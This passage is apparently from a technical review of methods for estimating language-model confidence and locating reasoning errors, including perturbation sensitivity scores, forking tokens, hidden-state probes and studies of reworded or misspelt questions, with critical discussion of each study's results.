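*Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, was less favourable to CCPS. It compared CCPS with other detectors on five models that answer questions about images. The detectors were trained on 20,000 questions from one dataset, and 59% of the test questions came from other sources, including medical images and financial charts. CCPS averaged an AUROC of 0.631, while SAPLMA and P(IK), the probes that had scored close to chance in the earlier paper, reached 0.729 and 0.766. On one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, CCPS scored 0.449, which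 is worse than chance.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to CCPS, because the researchers tuned P(IK) for each model but kept the published settings for CCPS, and the best perturbation size may vary between models. But SAPLMA also used its published settings and still did better than CCPS.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, also found poor transfer when they tested a method they call CCPS on three models with about 7 billion parameters. Its ECE was between 0.07 and 0.09 on held-out MMLU questions. On four new question sets, its ECE was higher than the unadjusted model's in nine of twelve comparisons and reached 0.59 in one. However, they may have tested a different method from the original CCPS, because they expand the initials differently and their version changes which answers the models choose, while the original only scores them.

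Some evidence suggests that CCPS would transfer better than this. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of features from ordinary runs. Raw hidden states were hard to beat on questions like those used in training, but compact summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities, kept more of their accuracy on new tasks. CCPS also relies on compact summaries, but Srey and colleagues didn't test it, and the results on image questions suggest the opposite.

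CCPS remains untested on long written reasoning. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates other methods on 347,496 solutions from six reasoning models, but excludes CCPS on the grounds that perturbing thousands of tokens per solution is infeasible. The computation alone doesn't seem prohibitive. On Llama-3.1-8B, perturbing a token five times means applying the output matrix of about 525 million weights five times, which is roughly a third of the work of one pass through the model. Storing the results and combining thousands of tokens into one score may be the harder problem. The best method in the benchmark, a classifier that reads the text of the solution, reached an AUROC of only 0.672.

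Luan and colleagues tested transfer by training probes on TriviaQA alone. On CoQA and PopQA, these probes had an AUPRC 0.047 to 0.215 lower than probes trained on those datasets, a wider range than the 5 to 16 points they mention. The transferred probes still beat the three baselines that needed no training on hidden states by at least 0.10. But the comparison didn't include an ordinary probe trained on TriviaQA, so we can't tell from it whether the stability constraint improves transfer.

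Neither the CCPS paper nor the Lyapunov Probe paper reports training a detector on one language model and testing it on another. CCPS calculates the same 75 features for every model, so one could at least try to reuse a trained classifier. A Lyapunov Probe takes hidden states as input, and the individual values in them mean different things in different models, so it would need retraining for each one.

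## Finding the wrong step inside a solution

CCPS and Lyapunov Probes give one score to a whole answer, so someone who doubts a thirty-sentence solution still has to find the mistake. Wen and colleagues narrow down where it is by scoring every token of a finished solution for sensitivity and picking out the sentences with the highest scores.

### Two scores for every token

Both scores start from log p(x_t | H), the log-probability of the token x_t that the model wrote, given the embeddings H of everything before it. The solution stays fixed, and the model only recalculates its probabilities.

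The random score is the variance of this log-probability over the 20 noisy passes. Wen and colleagues give the noise a standard deviation of 0.001 for every number in the embeddings:

random score = Var_ε [ log p(x_t | H + ε) ]

One noisy pass covers the whole solution, because each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it.

The directed score, which the paper calls adversarial, replaces chance with a gradient. Let F be the sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens in the solution. The gradient ∇F shows which way to move each number in the embeddings to make the whole solution less likely. The researchers move every number by α = 0.0001 in that direction and record how far each token's log-probability drops:

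directed score = log p(x_t | H) − log p(x_t | H − α · sign(∇F))

This needs one backward pass, to get the gradient, and one forward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B it took 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.90 seconds for the 20 random passes. The backward pass needs about 3 GB of extra memory.

Wen and colleagues interpret a high directed score as a sign that a token's instability is tied to the reasoning as a whole, because the push that weakens the token also weakens the solution. But F is a sum over tokens, so a few very sensitive tokens can dominate its gradient. The push then mainly affects those tokens, regardless of their role in the reasoning.

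Neither score is independent of token probability. When only two tokens are plausible, the random score is approximately

σ² (1 − p)² ‖g‖²

where p is the probability of the token that the model wrote and g is the gradient from the margin formula. The factor (1 − p)² shrinks quickly as the model becomes more confident. A wrong token with a probability of 99% needs a gradient 50 times as steep as one with a probability of 50% to get the same score, so a confident mistake can easily escape.

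### The football example

In the puzzle about players who swap positions, the model wrongly wrote "left" after Claire traded places with Alice, the right midfielder. It gave this word a much higher probability than the harmless "At" that began its concluding sentence.

Noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696, but that of "At" only from 0.252 to 0.248. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), "left" fell by 0.40 and "At" by 0.02, a drop about 19 times as large for "left". This difference more than outweighs the factor (1 − p), which favours "At".

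The researchers also let the model continue from the alternative words. In this example, at least, replacing "At" did not change the answer, but replacing the sensitive word, "left", with "right" led the model to the correct answer, that Claire is the right midfielder.

### The first wrong step

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on competition problems from MATH and logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. For each model, the researchers collected 300 solutions with at least one wrong step from each dataset. They treated each sentence as a step and gave it the highest score of any of its tokens. Then they flagged the top 10% of sentences and counted how often the first wrong step was among them. Later wrong steps, which may follow correctly from the first, didn't count.

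The other methods included token entropy and TokUR, which perturbs the weights instead of the embeddings. CCP adjusts token probabilities by discounting alternatives that mean the same thing, and TokenSAR does so by giving more weight to words that matter to the meaning. The last method, from *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024), samples several responses and gives a higher confidence score to statements that are well connected across them. The table gives the percentage of solutions in which each method flagged the first wrong step.

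| Method | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen | MATH, Mistral | Logic, Llama | Logic, Qwen | Logic, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 20 | 23 | 14 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| TokUR | 27 | 26 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 25 |
| CCP | 20 | 31 | 21 | 27 | 30 | 20 |
| TokenSAR | 20 | 26 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 22 |
| Graph method | 21 | 20 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 16 |
| Random perturbation | 40 | 33 | 31 | 33 | 38 | 28 |
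| Directed perturbation | 45 | 35 | 34 | 42 | 40 | 35 |

Directed perturbation ranked first in every column, and random perturbation ranked second. This is the best evidence so far that sensitivity adds information beyond token probabilities, because all the methods scored the same solutions. Neither differences in question difficulty nor the tendency of wrong solutions to be longer can explain the result, though that tendency accounted for much of TokUR's success on whole answers.

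Directed perturbation led the best rival by 18 points for Llama on MATH but by only 4 for Qwen. When the researchers flagged 20% of the sentences instead, it found 52% of Qwen's first errors on MATH and CCP found 50%. Results were similar to those in the main test at a higher sampling temperature, and when only solutions with wrong final answers were included.

The paper also doesn't give a chance level to compare these percentages with. It should be somewhat above 10%, because the method always flags at least one sentence. In a five-sentence solution, picking one sentence at random finds the first wrong step 20% of the time. So entropy's 13% and 14% for Mistral may be hardly better than guessing.

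Entropy looks more useful in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied a small reasoning model on competition problems. Average entropy spiked in the segments where the model's reasoning first went wrong. The two results are compatible because entropy can be higher at errors on average and still rank them poorly within a solution. Harmless choices of wording, such as "At", also produce high entropy.

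GPT-5.6 labelled the first wrong step. A person checked 180 of its labels on MATH and the logic puzzles and agreed with 169 (93.9%). The person started from GPT-5.6's label and looked for earlier errors, which is easier than finding the error unaided and may make agreement more likely. Mislabelled steps probably lower every method's score, so they are unlikely to have caused the lead.

The researchers repeated the test with two newer models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used 100 flawed solutions from each model, and solutions averaged about 2,000 tokens. Directed perturbation found 32% and 36% of the first errors, respectively, compared with 26% and 29% for random perturbation and 23% and 30% for CCP, the best competing method. With 20% of the sentences flagged, directed perturbation led TokenSAR by only one point on Qwen3.5, 50% to 49%.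 With 100 solutions per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points, so the lead is less certain here. The researchers left out TokUR and the graph method, each the best competing method in part of the main test, because of the work or computation they would have required.

### Correct steps that are easy to get wrong

A sensitive step may also be correct. In one solution, Llama had to combine −4 and −6/7 and correctly wrote −34/7. The token "34" had a high score. When the researchers had Llama rewrite that sentence ten times, it wrote −32/7 five times and −38/7 once.

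Wen and colleagues define the risk of such a fragile step as the probability that a rewritten version is wrong, given that everything before it is right. In this example the risk is 0.6. To test whether their scores find fragile steps, they collected solutions in which every step was correct but at most 70% of repeated runs agreed on the final answer. They flagged 10% of the sentences, had the model rewrite each flagged sentence ten times, and recorded the highest risk.

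For Llama on MATH, this highest risk averaged 0.31 with directed perturbation, 0.27 with random perturbation, and 0.23 with both TokUR and token entropy. For Qwen, the figures were 0.22, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.14. Directed perturbation also led on the logic puzzles. Random perturbation was less consistent. With 20% of the sentences flagged, it tied with TokUR for Llama on MATH and fell slightly behind on logic. Because the researchers rewrote only flagged sentences, we don't know how risky the riskiest sentence in each solution was, or what share of the fragile steps each method found.

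This result makes the scores more useful for finding where a model might slip, but less useful for finding actual mistakes, because flagged correct steps such as "34" count as false alarms. The better a score is at finding fragile correct steps, the less a high value by itself indicates that a step is wrong.

### Solutions that may contain no error

The main test uses solutions already known to contain an error. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance whether a solution contains one, and the method flags at least one sentence even when every step is correct. Using it to warn of errors would require a threshold that works across questions, but scores may not be comparable between questions. The researchers plot unscaled scores for three solutions on which repeated runs mostly agreed and three that contained errors. The flawed solutions tended to have higher peaks, but six solutions are far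 too few to establish a pattern. The paper doesn't show that sensitivity can separate right answers from wrong ones on the reasoning tasks, because it reports no AUROC for that comparison.

Wen and colleagues suggest using a different signal, agreement between runs, to decide which solutions need inspection. In their trial, the model answered each question ten times. If more than 70% of the runs agreed, the majority answer stood. Otherwise GPT-5.6 inspected the flagged steps of one solution that had reached the majority answer, and the model used GPT-5.6's comments to revise that solution.

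On 100 counting and probability problems, Llama's majority answer was right 57% of the time. Inspecting the steps flagged by token entropy raised this to 62%, and inspecting those flagged by directed perturbation raised it to 70%. The choice of steps therefore seems to matter, though much of the help came from a far stronger model. The procedure also misses stable errors, because no one inspects a solution when all ten runs make the same mistake.

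Someone inspecting a solution can still miss a confident error. Qwen correctly worked out that a tractor was the second oldest of five vehicles, then wrote "Second newest: Tractor". The score rose slightly at the start of "Tractor", but several harmless tokens, including "ranking" and "Newest", scored higher.

### False claims in biographies

The methods' ranking reversed when the models wrote celebrity biographies. Wen and colleagues used FActScore, a benchmark for checking the individual claims in a text, to measure how well each method separated false claims from true ones. The graph method, which compares several sampled biographies, had an AUROC of 0.778 for Llama, 0.878 for Qwen and 0.887 for Mistral. Directed perturbation had AUROCs of 0.678, 0.599 and 0.586 for the same three models, in that order. For Qwen and Mistral, both perturbation scores did worse than plain token probability.

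Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts depend only weakly on the text before them, so disturbing that text has little effect on them. In a calculation, by contrast, the next number has to follow from earlier ones. A model that doesn't know where someone was born might name Leeds in one biography and Hull in another. Sampling again exposes the guess, but slightly disturbing the text of the Leeds biography may not. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence they cite comes from studies of summaries, not biographies.

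The way the tests count errors may also contribute to the reversal. In a calculation, every sentence after the first mistake may disagree with other samples, so the graph method gets no credit for the many later sentences it flags, whereas in a biography every false claim counts. The AUROC may also compare claims from different biographies, which would put the perturbation method at a disadvantage if its scores aren't comparable between responses.

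The graph may not be essential to the result. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of scoring claims in long texts. Checking how strongly the other sampled responses support a claim did as well as or better than more complex methods, including graph-based ones.

### Forking tokens

Sensitivity shows how easily noise changes a token's probability, but not whether a different token would change the answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured this effect directly and looked for forking tokens, where choosing a likely alternative leads to very different outcomes.

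Their method starts with one ordinary answer from the model. At each position, they take every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and have the model write 30 continuations from each. They then combine the final answers:

outcome distribution at t = Σ_w p(w) × (distribution of final answers after token w)

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing "Mia" as the next word and a 40% chance of writing "Robin", and each word always leads to an answer with that name. The outcome distribution is then 60% "Mia" and 40% "Robin". Once the model writes "Mia", the probability of that answer jumps to 100%. A statistical model searches the sequence of outcome distributions for such jumps.

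In a real case similar to this toy one, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972 as a step towards its answer. Before the model wrote "Mia", the most common outcome was the correct one, Robin Tunney. After that word, nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. From then on, the model was almost certain of its wrong answer, so a confidence score taken at the end would have missed the earlier doubt.

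Bigelow and colleagues found at least one jump in 27% of the answers they analysed on GSM8K, 43% on MMLU and 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names, but in none on a coin-flipping task. Some forks came at unexpected places, such as an opening bracket. In most answers without a jump, the model favoured the same outcome throughout. That outcome could still be wrong, and the model that always answers 22 to Ana's question would have no forks. A fork shows that the answer depends on a token, but not which branch is right.

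Finding the forks in a single answer took about a million tokens and cost about $2. Entropy is a cheaper substitute, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that it often picks out choices between equivalent wordings, such as "company" and "company's", which don't affect the outcome. Wen and colleagues left the resampling method out of their comparison because they considered it too expensive, so we have examples like "left" but don't know how often sensitive tokens are forks.

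The steps that noise changes most easily may differ from those that most influence the final answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled whole sentences and found that those that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty influenced the final answer more than those that did calculations or recalled facts. An arithmetic slip may therefore be easy to trigger with noise but also easy for the model to correct later.

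Small changes in the outcome distribution can also be an artefact of sampling. With 30 continuations, the estimated frequency of an answer that occurs half the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used up to 1,000 continuations per token and found that most of the fluctuation disappeared, leaving smooth stretches separated by sharp forks. They then smoothed smaller samples by pooling neighbouring positions between forks, which cut the computation to about an eighth with only a small loss of accuracy, though smoothing gave no benefit at the largest forks.

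Another possibility is to predict the outcome distribution from hidden states. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to do this for Llama-3.2-3B. Its prediction error was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a probe that used another model's hidden states for the same text, so Llama's states seem to contain information that the words alone don't. But the experiment covered only ten questions and tested the probe on held-out tokens from those same questions. Since the distribution barely changes between forks, a held-out token often has a near-identical neighbour in the training data.

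### First errors and lost chances

A model can notice and correct a mistake, so the first wrong step may not be the one that ruins a solution. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked instead for the step at which a solution becomes unrecoverable. They cut off wrong solutions from two Qwen3 models at regular intervals and had the model finish them several times from each point. They marked the first point from which the success rate stayed at 10% or less for the rest of the solution.

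Solutions that became unrecoverable partway typically did so about 70% of the way through for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Zhu and colleagues had an AI judge mark where reasoning became invalid, and over 85% of those points fell in the first 30% of the solution. The two results come from different models and problems, but they also locate different points, and a method that is good at finding where reasoning becomes invalid may be poor at finding where a solution becomes unrecoverable, or vice versa.

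A step's position alone was a strong predictor of whether it was the unrecoverable one. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the 4-billion-parameter model's hidden states to find the unrecoverable step, and compared it with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five probes did beat it under one of two training set-ups, so the hidden states may contain some information beyond position. The researchers suspect their labels, based on only 4 to 16 continuations per point, were too noisy to show it.

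Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, had more success locating the first wrong step. Their detector tracks how hidden states change from one step to the next, without added noise. It beat entropy-based methods on data like its training data, but its performance dropped sharply on new datasets and models. A second version transferred well, but it requires labels showing which steps are correct before it can score them.

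The perturbation scores avoid this problem because they need no training, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare them with a rule based on position, which could be hard to beat. If the failures that Zhu and colleagues recorded fell evenly within the first 30% of each solution, flagging a third of that stretch, or 10% of the whole, would find about 28% of them. TokUR found about the same share of first errors on MATH, although the rule might do much worse on the shorter solutions in that test.

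## Reworded questions and right answers that turn wrong

Changing a character's name or misspelling a word shouldn't change the answer to a maths problem. Researchers can therefore test a model's fragility by asking the same question in two wordings and comparing the answers, without adding noise to the model's internals. Most start with questions the model gets right and look for rewordings that make it answer wrongly. The successful run shows what the model should have done, which makes the failure easier to analyse. But these studies leave out every question the model got wrong in its original wording.

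### Counting the layers where a difference grows

Han and colleagues used 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, of which 341 differ in the characters' names and 336 in the format of the numbers. All three models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the flips. The table gives the share of pairs that flipped.

| Model | New names | New number format | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
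| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

The rates for number formats are surprisingly high for changes like "$5" to "5 dollars". Mistral flipped on 63.1% of those problems, so it must have solved at least that share in their original form. But Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that a later version of Mistral-7B solved only 39.7% of GSM8K problems. The two teams used different prompts and selections of problems, which may explain the gap. Some of the flips could also be artefacts, for instance if the scoring software misread the final number more often in one format.

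To see how flips develop inside a model, Han and colleagues used the logit lens. This technique applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if it were the last, and shows which token the model would favour at that point. At each layer ℓ they compared the probabilities under the two wordings and calculated Δ_ℓ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Their Cascading Amplification Index (CAI) is the share of layers at which this divergence grows:

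CAI = (number of layers ℓ from ℓ₀ to L − 1 with Δ_(ℓ+1) > Δ_ℓ) / (L − ℓ₀)

Here L is the number of layers and ℓ₀ is the first layer where the top tokens for the two wordings differ. A value of 1 means the divergence grows at every layer after ℓ₀, and 0 means it never grows.

The CAI predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen. The position of ℓ₀ alone gave 0.579, 0.540 and 0.605, so the simpler measure did better for Qwen. All of these values are low, and the average CAI for flips was close to the average for the other pairs (0.500 and 0.472 for Qwen). The other pairs include questions the model got wrong in both wordings, so the AUROC doesn't measure how well the CAI separates fragile right answers from robust ones.

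One weakness of the CAI is that it measures how often the divergence grows but not by how much. If the divergence goes from 0.01 to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the CAI is 1. If it jumps from 0.01 to 0.50 and then falls to 0.49 and 0.48, the CAI is only 1/3, although the two wordings lead to very different predictions. In Mistral, the average divergence at the final layer was 9.9 times as large for flips as for other pairs. The size of the divergence might therefore predict flips better than the CAI does, but at the final layer a large divergence shows little more than that the output has changed.

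Han and colleagues also tried to undo 60 flips per model. Copying hidden states from the original run restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. Zeroing the output of one layer's feed-forward part restored it in 29 of Qwen's 60 cases. They take this as evidence that the part helped to cause the failure. However, they tried all 28 of Qwen's layers and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. Perhaps the right answer was only slightly less likely than the wrong one, so many crude changes could have restored it.

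### Margin, displacement and gain

Hu and colleagues measured how close the competing answers were. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and rewrote each in six ways, for example by adding a distracting detail. The models answered with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers kept only the questions each model got right in the original wording, which left 399 for Qwen3-32B and 428 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma changed its answer on 185 of its 2,568 rewrites (7.2%).

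Their score combines three quantities:

- The margin M is the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the wrong options, measured on the original question.
- The incoming displacement D_in is the length of the shift that the rewording causes in the hidden state of the prompt's last token, measured where that state enters a chosen window of layers.
- The gain G is the length of the shift at the end of the window divided by D_in (plus a small constant that prevents division by zero).

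For example, a shift of length 40 that grows to 60 has a gain of 1.5. A logistic regression turns the three standardised quantities into a probability of a flip:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_M M + β_D D_in + β_G G

In the fitted score, a larger margin lowers the risk, while a larger displacement or gain raises it.

For Qwen, displacement halfway through the layers alone had an AUROC of 0.462, slightly worse than guessing. The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.869, and adding the halfway displacement and its growth up to the final layer raised this to the 0.907 mentioned earlier. A much narrower window, from layer 52 to 54 of 64, raised it to 0.953. For Gemma, the margin alone reached 0.787, and the full score, with a window from layer 38 to 45 of 60, reached 0.910.

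The researchers tested the score on questions and kinds of rewriting that it had not been fitted to, so its performance couldn't come from memorising a question or a style of rewriting. For each test, they set aside one of the six kinds of rewriting and a fifth of the questions, then fitted the regression to the other five kinds and the remaining questions. For Qwen, the score's AUROC was between 0.945 and 0.959 for all six kinds.

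This procedure protects the regression weights, but not the choice of window. Hu and colleagues chose layers 52 to 54 after comparing several depths on the same set of questions. The AUROC was 0.923 for the window ending at layer 52, 0.953 for the one ending at 54 and 0.916 for the one ending at 56. The best of several results tends to be high partly by chance, so 0.953 is probably somewhat too high.

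The score did less well on new material. When the researchers applied it unchanged to rewrites of ReClor, a set of logical-reasoning questions, its AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.956 for the margin alone. Answers flipped on only 15 of the 604 rewrites, so chance may explain the difference. The score also overestimated the risk of a flip, predicting 10.0% on average when the actual rate was 2.5%. Replacing the gain with the displacement at the end of the window raised the AUROC to 0.978, but the researchers developed this version after seeing the first result.

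Comparisons within a question give better evidence that displacement and gain provide information the margin doesn't. On 92 of the MMLU questions, some rewrites made Qwen flip and others didn't. The margin is computed from the original question, so it is the same for every rewrite and can't be used to predict which ones cause a flip. When a rewrite that caused a flip was paired with one that didn't, the sum of displacement and gain was higher for the one that did in 81.4% of pairs. A model given only the kind of rewriting ranked 62.1% of pairs correctly.

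Hu and colleagues also used the score to find fragile wordings before anyone saw the answers, searching through thousands of new rewrites of 241 other MMLU questions. Qwen's answers flipped on 20.0% of the rewrites selected by the search, compared with 2.5% of a low-risk comparison group.

Some of these flips may not be mistakes, because the rewriting may have changed the task. In a later check of part of the MMLU set, an AI screener rejected all the examples from three of the six kinds of rewriting for this reason. The AUROC was nearly the same for accepted rewrites (0.953) and rejected ones (0.961), so the ranking doesn't depend on the doubtful rewrites.

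The score still can't serve as an error signal, because it needs the correct answer both to compute the margin and to select the questions. The first problem is easier to solve. On the selected questions, the model chooses the correct option, so M equals the ordinary decision margin, which anyone can calculate without the answer key. But on a question the model gets wrong, the ordinary margin is the lead of a wrong answer over its closest rival. If that lead is large, the score will predict that the answer is unlikely to change, which may be true but doesn't show that the answer is correct.

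### Why the size of a shift is not enough

Displacement alone predicts flips poorly because a long shift can raise the correct answer's margin as easily as lower it. In the earlier toy example, the hidden state is (2, 5), and its first number is the margin. A rewording shifts this state by (0, 3) at the start of the window, and by the end the shift has become either (4, 3) or (−4, 3). Both shifts have length 5, so displacement and gain are the same. But the first raises the margin to 6, while the second lowers it to −2 and flips the model's answer.

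Hu and colleagues' proof works the same way in thousands of dimensions. It splits the final shift into a part along the initial shift and a sideways part at right angles to it. Turning the sideways part to any other direction at right angles to the initial shift leaves the total length unchanged, by Pythagoras's theorem. If the margin depends at all on sideways movement, some of these turns raise it and others lower it. The proof establishes that direction can matter, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters in a real model.

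In an experiment on 72 flips, the researchers moved Qwen's hidden state at layer 54 halfway back towards its value in the original run. This restored the right answer in 51.4% of cases, while random moves of the same length did so in 2.8%. However, moving the state back also reduces its distance from the original, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the move's direction from the effect of the smaller distance.

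A second experiment used 44 questions on which one rewrite had flipped the answer and another had not. In the flipped run, the researchers replaced the direction of the sideways part with the direction from the successful run, keeping displacement and gain the same. The right answer returned in 33 cases (75%). Random turns through the same angle restored it about 39% of the time, perhaps because any large turn weakens a harmful shift. Putting the flipped run's direction into the successful run produced a wrong answer in 34.1% of cases, compared with about 1.1% for random turns. A smaller test on seven ReClor questions gave similar results.

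The opposite happened in Gemma, where the shift shrank without much benefit to the answer. The researchers pushed the model's hidden states at layer 38 in directions taken from other examples, and also in mirror images of those directions that brought the states equally close to the original run. For flipped rewrites, with directions taken from other kinds of rewriting, the mirror images reduced the later shift by 2.17 on average, compared with 0.92 for the real directions. But the mirror images restored the right answer in only 3 of 96 trials, compared with 5 for the real directions.

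Someone who knew how a shift affects the margin could predict flips very well, but would be close to calculating the answer itself. On ReClor, Hu and colleagues multiplied the shift at layer 54 by the margin's gradient and added the result to their score. This raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 1.000, though there were only 14 flips to predict. On the MMLU questions, the same calculation halfway through the network gave an AUROC of only 0.683, well below that of the margin alone. The linear margin formula works poorly for rewording that early in the network, probably because the later layers transform the shift and bring in information from other tokens.

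Whether rewording turns a right answer wrong also depends on the order of the answer options, which has nothing to do with the reasoning. Hu and colleagues presented the same ReClor rewrites with the options in four different orders. Among questions that Qwen got right in every order before rewording, 32 rewrites led to a wrong answer in at least one order. Of these, 28 did so in exactly one order, and none did so in all four. A single change from right to wrong is therefore weak evidence that the model misunderstood the question.

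### Typing errors, filler and damaged numbers

The kind of rewording matters too. Zhu and colleagues altered 10% of the words in each question, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. In a third version, they added filler such as "um" and "you know". The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Original | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Filler |
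|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

Filler made almost no difference, although it made the questions longer. The researchers think this is because a misspelling breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, while filler leaves the other words intact. The unusual tokens also receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention. Errors typical of scanned text split words into even more pieces, but they lowered accuracy less than swapped letters did. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95% of its GSM8K problems without errors, 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the pieces produced by scanning errors are more familiar to the model.

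As with hidden-state shifts, the amount of disruption was a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B diverted less attention to misspelt words on GSM8K than on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but lost more accuracy on GSM8K. Which words the errors affected mattered most. Among 237 GSM8K cases that models had got right before the letters were swapped, 77% turned wrong if the swap affected a number and 33% if it didn't. After adjustment for whether a number was affected, neither the diverted attention nor the share of damaged tokens clearly predicted which answers would turn wrong.

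But damaging a number can change the question. If a swap turns Ana's 30 dollars into 03 dollars, a model that calculates with 3 is answering the question it received. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the original quantity from a damaged number, yet they describe their changes as preserving meaning. Some of their flips are therefore right answers to a different question. Damage to numbers doesn't explain all the flips, since a third of the cases without a damaged number also flipped.

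Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, avoided this problem by rejecting any rewrite that changed the numbers. The study altered 100 GSM8K problems, with up to five levels of severity for each kind of change, and measured accuracy with more weight on heavily altered questions. With misspellings and similar noise, o4-mini scored 98.9% on this measure, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 98.0% on the original questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 94.3% on the originals to 93.5%, while the small model phi4-mini fell from 72.3% to 47.2%. This suggests that strong models can handle a lot of misspelling when the numbers stay the same, but the two studies tested different models, so other factors may also contribute to the difference in results.

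Added text can lower a model's score if it looks relevant. In Golsefid's tests, plausible but irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 89.3% to 68.3% but did not affect Gemini 2.5 Flash. Contradictory instructions, such as a command to disregard part of the problem, lowered every model's score, even o4-mini's, which fell to 87.1%.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models usually lose less accuracy, but how much they lose depends on the kind of noise. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B lost about one point on GSM8K from neighbouring-key errors but 13 points from swapped letters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama in the table lost 18 and 28 points respectively.

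Extended reasoning didn't prevent the damage from typing errors. When questions contained neighbouring-key errors, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 9.3 points across four datasets with its reasoning mode off and 14.7 with reasoning set to high. Zhu and colleagues suggest that in a longer chain of reasoning, an early misreading affects more steps. But they used only 100 questions per dataset, and on PIQA, a test of practical common sense, the model lost 8 points with reasoning and 16 without it. The results are too noisy to show that reasoning generally makes the damage worse.

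*Fragile Thoughts* tested the effect of noise introduced partway through the reasoning. The researchers gave 13 models partly completed GSM8K solutions, each altered in one of five ways, and had the models finish them. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Change to the partial solution | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 18.0 | 58 | 7 |
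| Result converted to another unit | 8.6 | 33 | 8 |
| False result attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Steps left out | 2.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant remarks added | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

A wrong equation hurt performance the most, and the drop shrank by about 17 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That figure is rough because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the proprietary models. Irrelevant remarks hardly mattered at any size, but that test was easy. In all three examples printed in the paper, the text with added remarks already contains the final answer, so the model only has to copy it. The result for units is also uncertain, because some questions don't specify which unit the answer should use.

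### From changed answers back to original errors

None of these studies tests whether unstable questions are the ones that models get wrong as originally worded. Hu and colleagues analyse only answers that were right at the start, and Zhu and colleagues do the same when they predict flips. Han and colleagues report right answers that become wrong but not the reverse. Golsefid and *Fragile Thoughts* compare average accuracy before and after a change, which doesn't show what happened to each question.

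Researchers can learn something from average accuracy if they also count the changed answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording the questions changed between 8% and 23% of their answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Others may have gone from one wrong answer to another, so at least half of the changed answers were originally wrong.

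If rewording turned as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, a changed answer would be a useful warning of error for a model that makes few mistakes. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and rewording turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right but leaves the other 900 unchanged. Half of the changed answers were originally wrong, compared with a fifth of all answers. But 150 of the 200 wrong answers didn't change, so a warning based on changes would have an AUROC of only 0.59.

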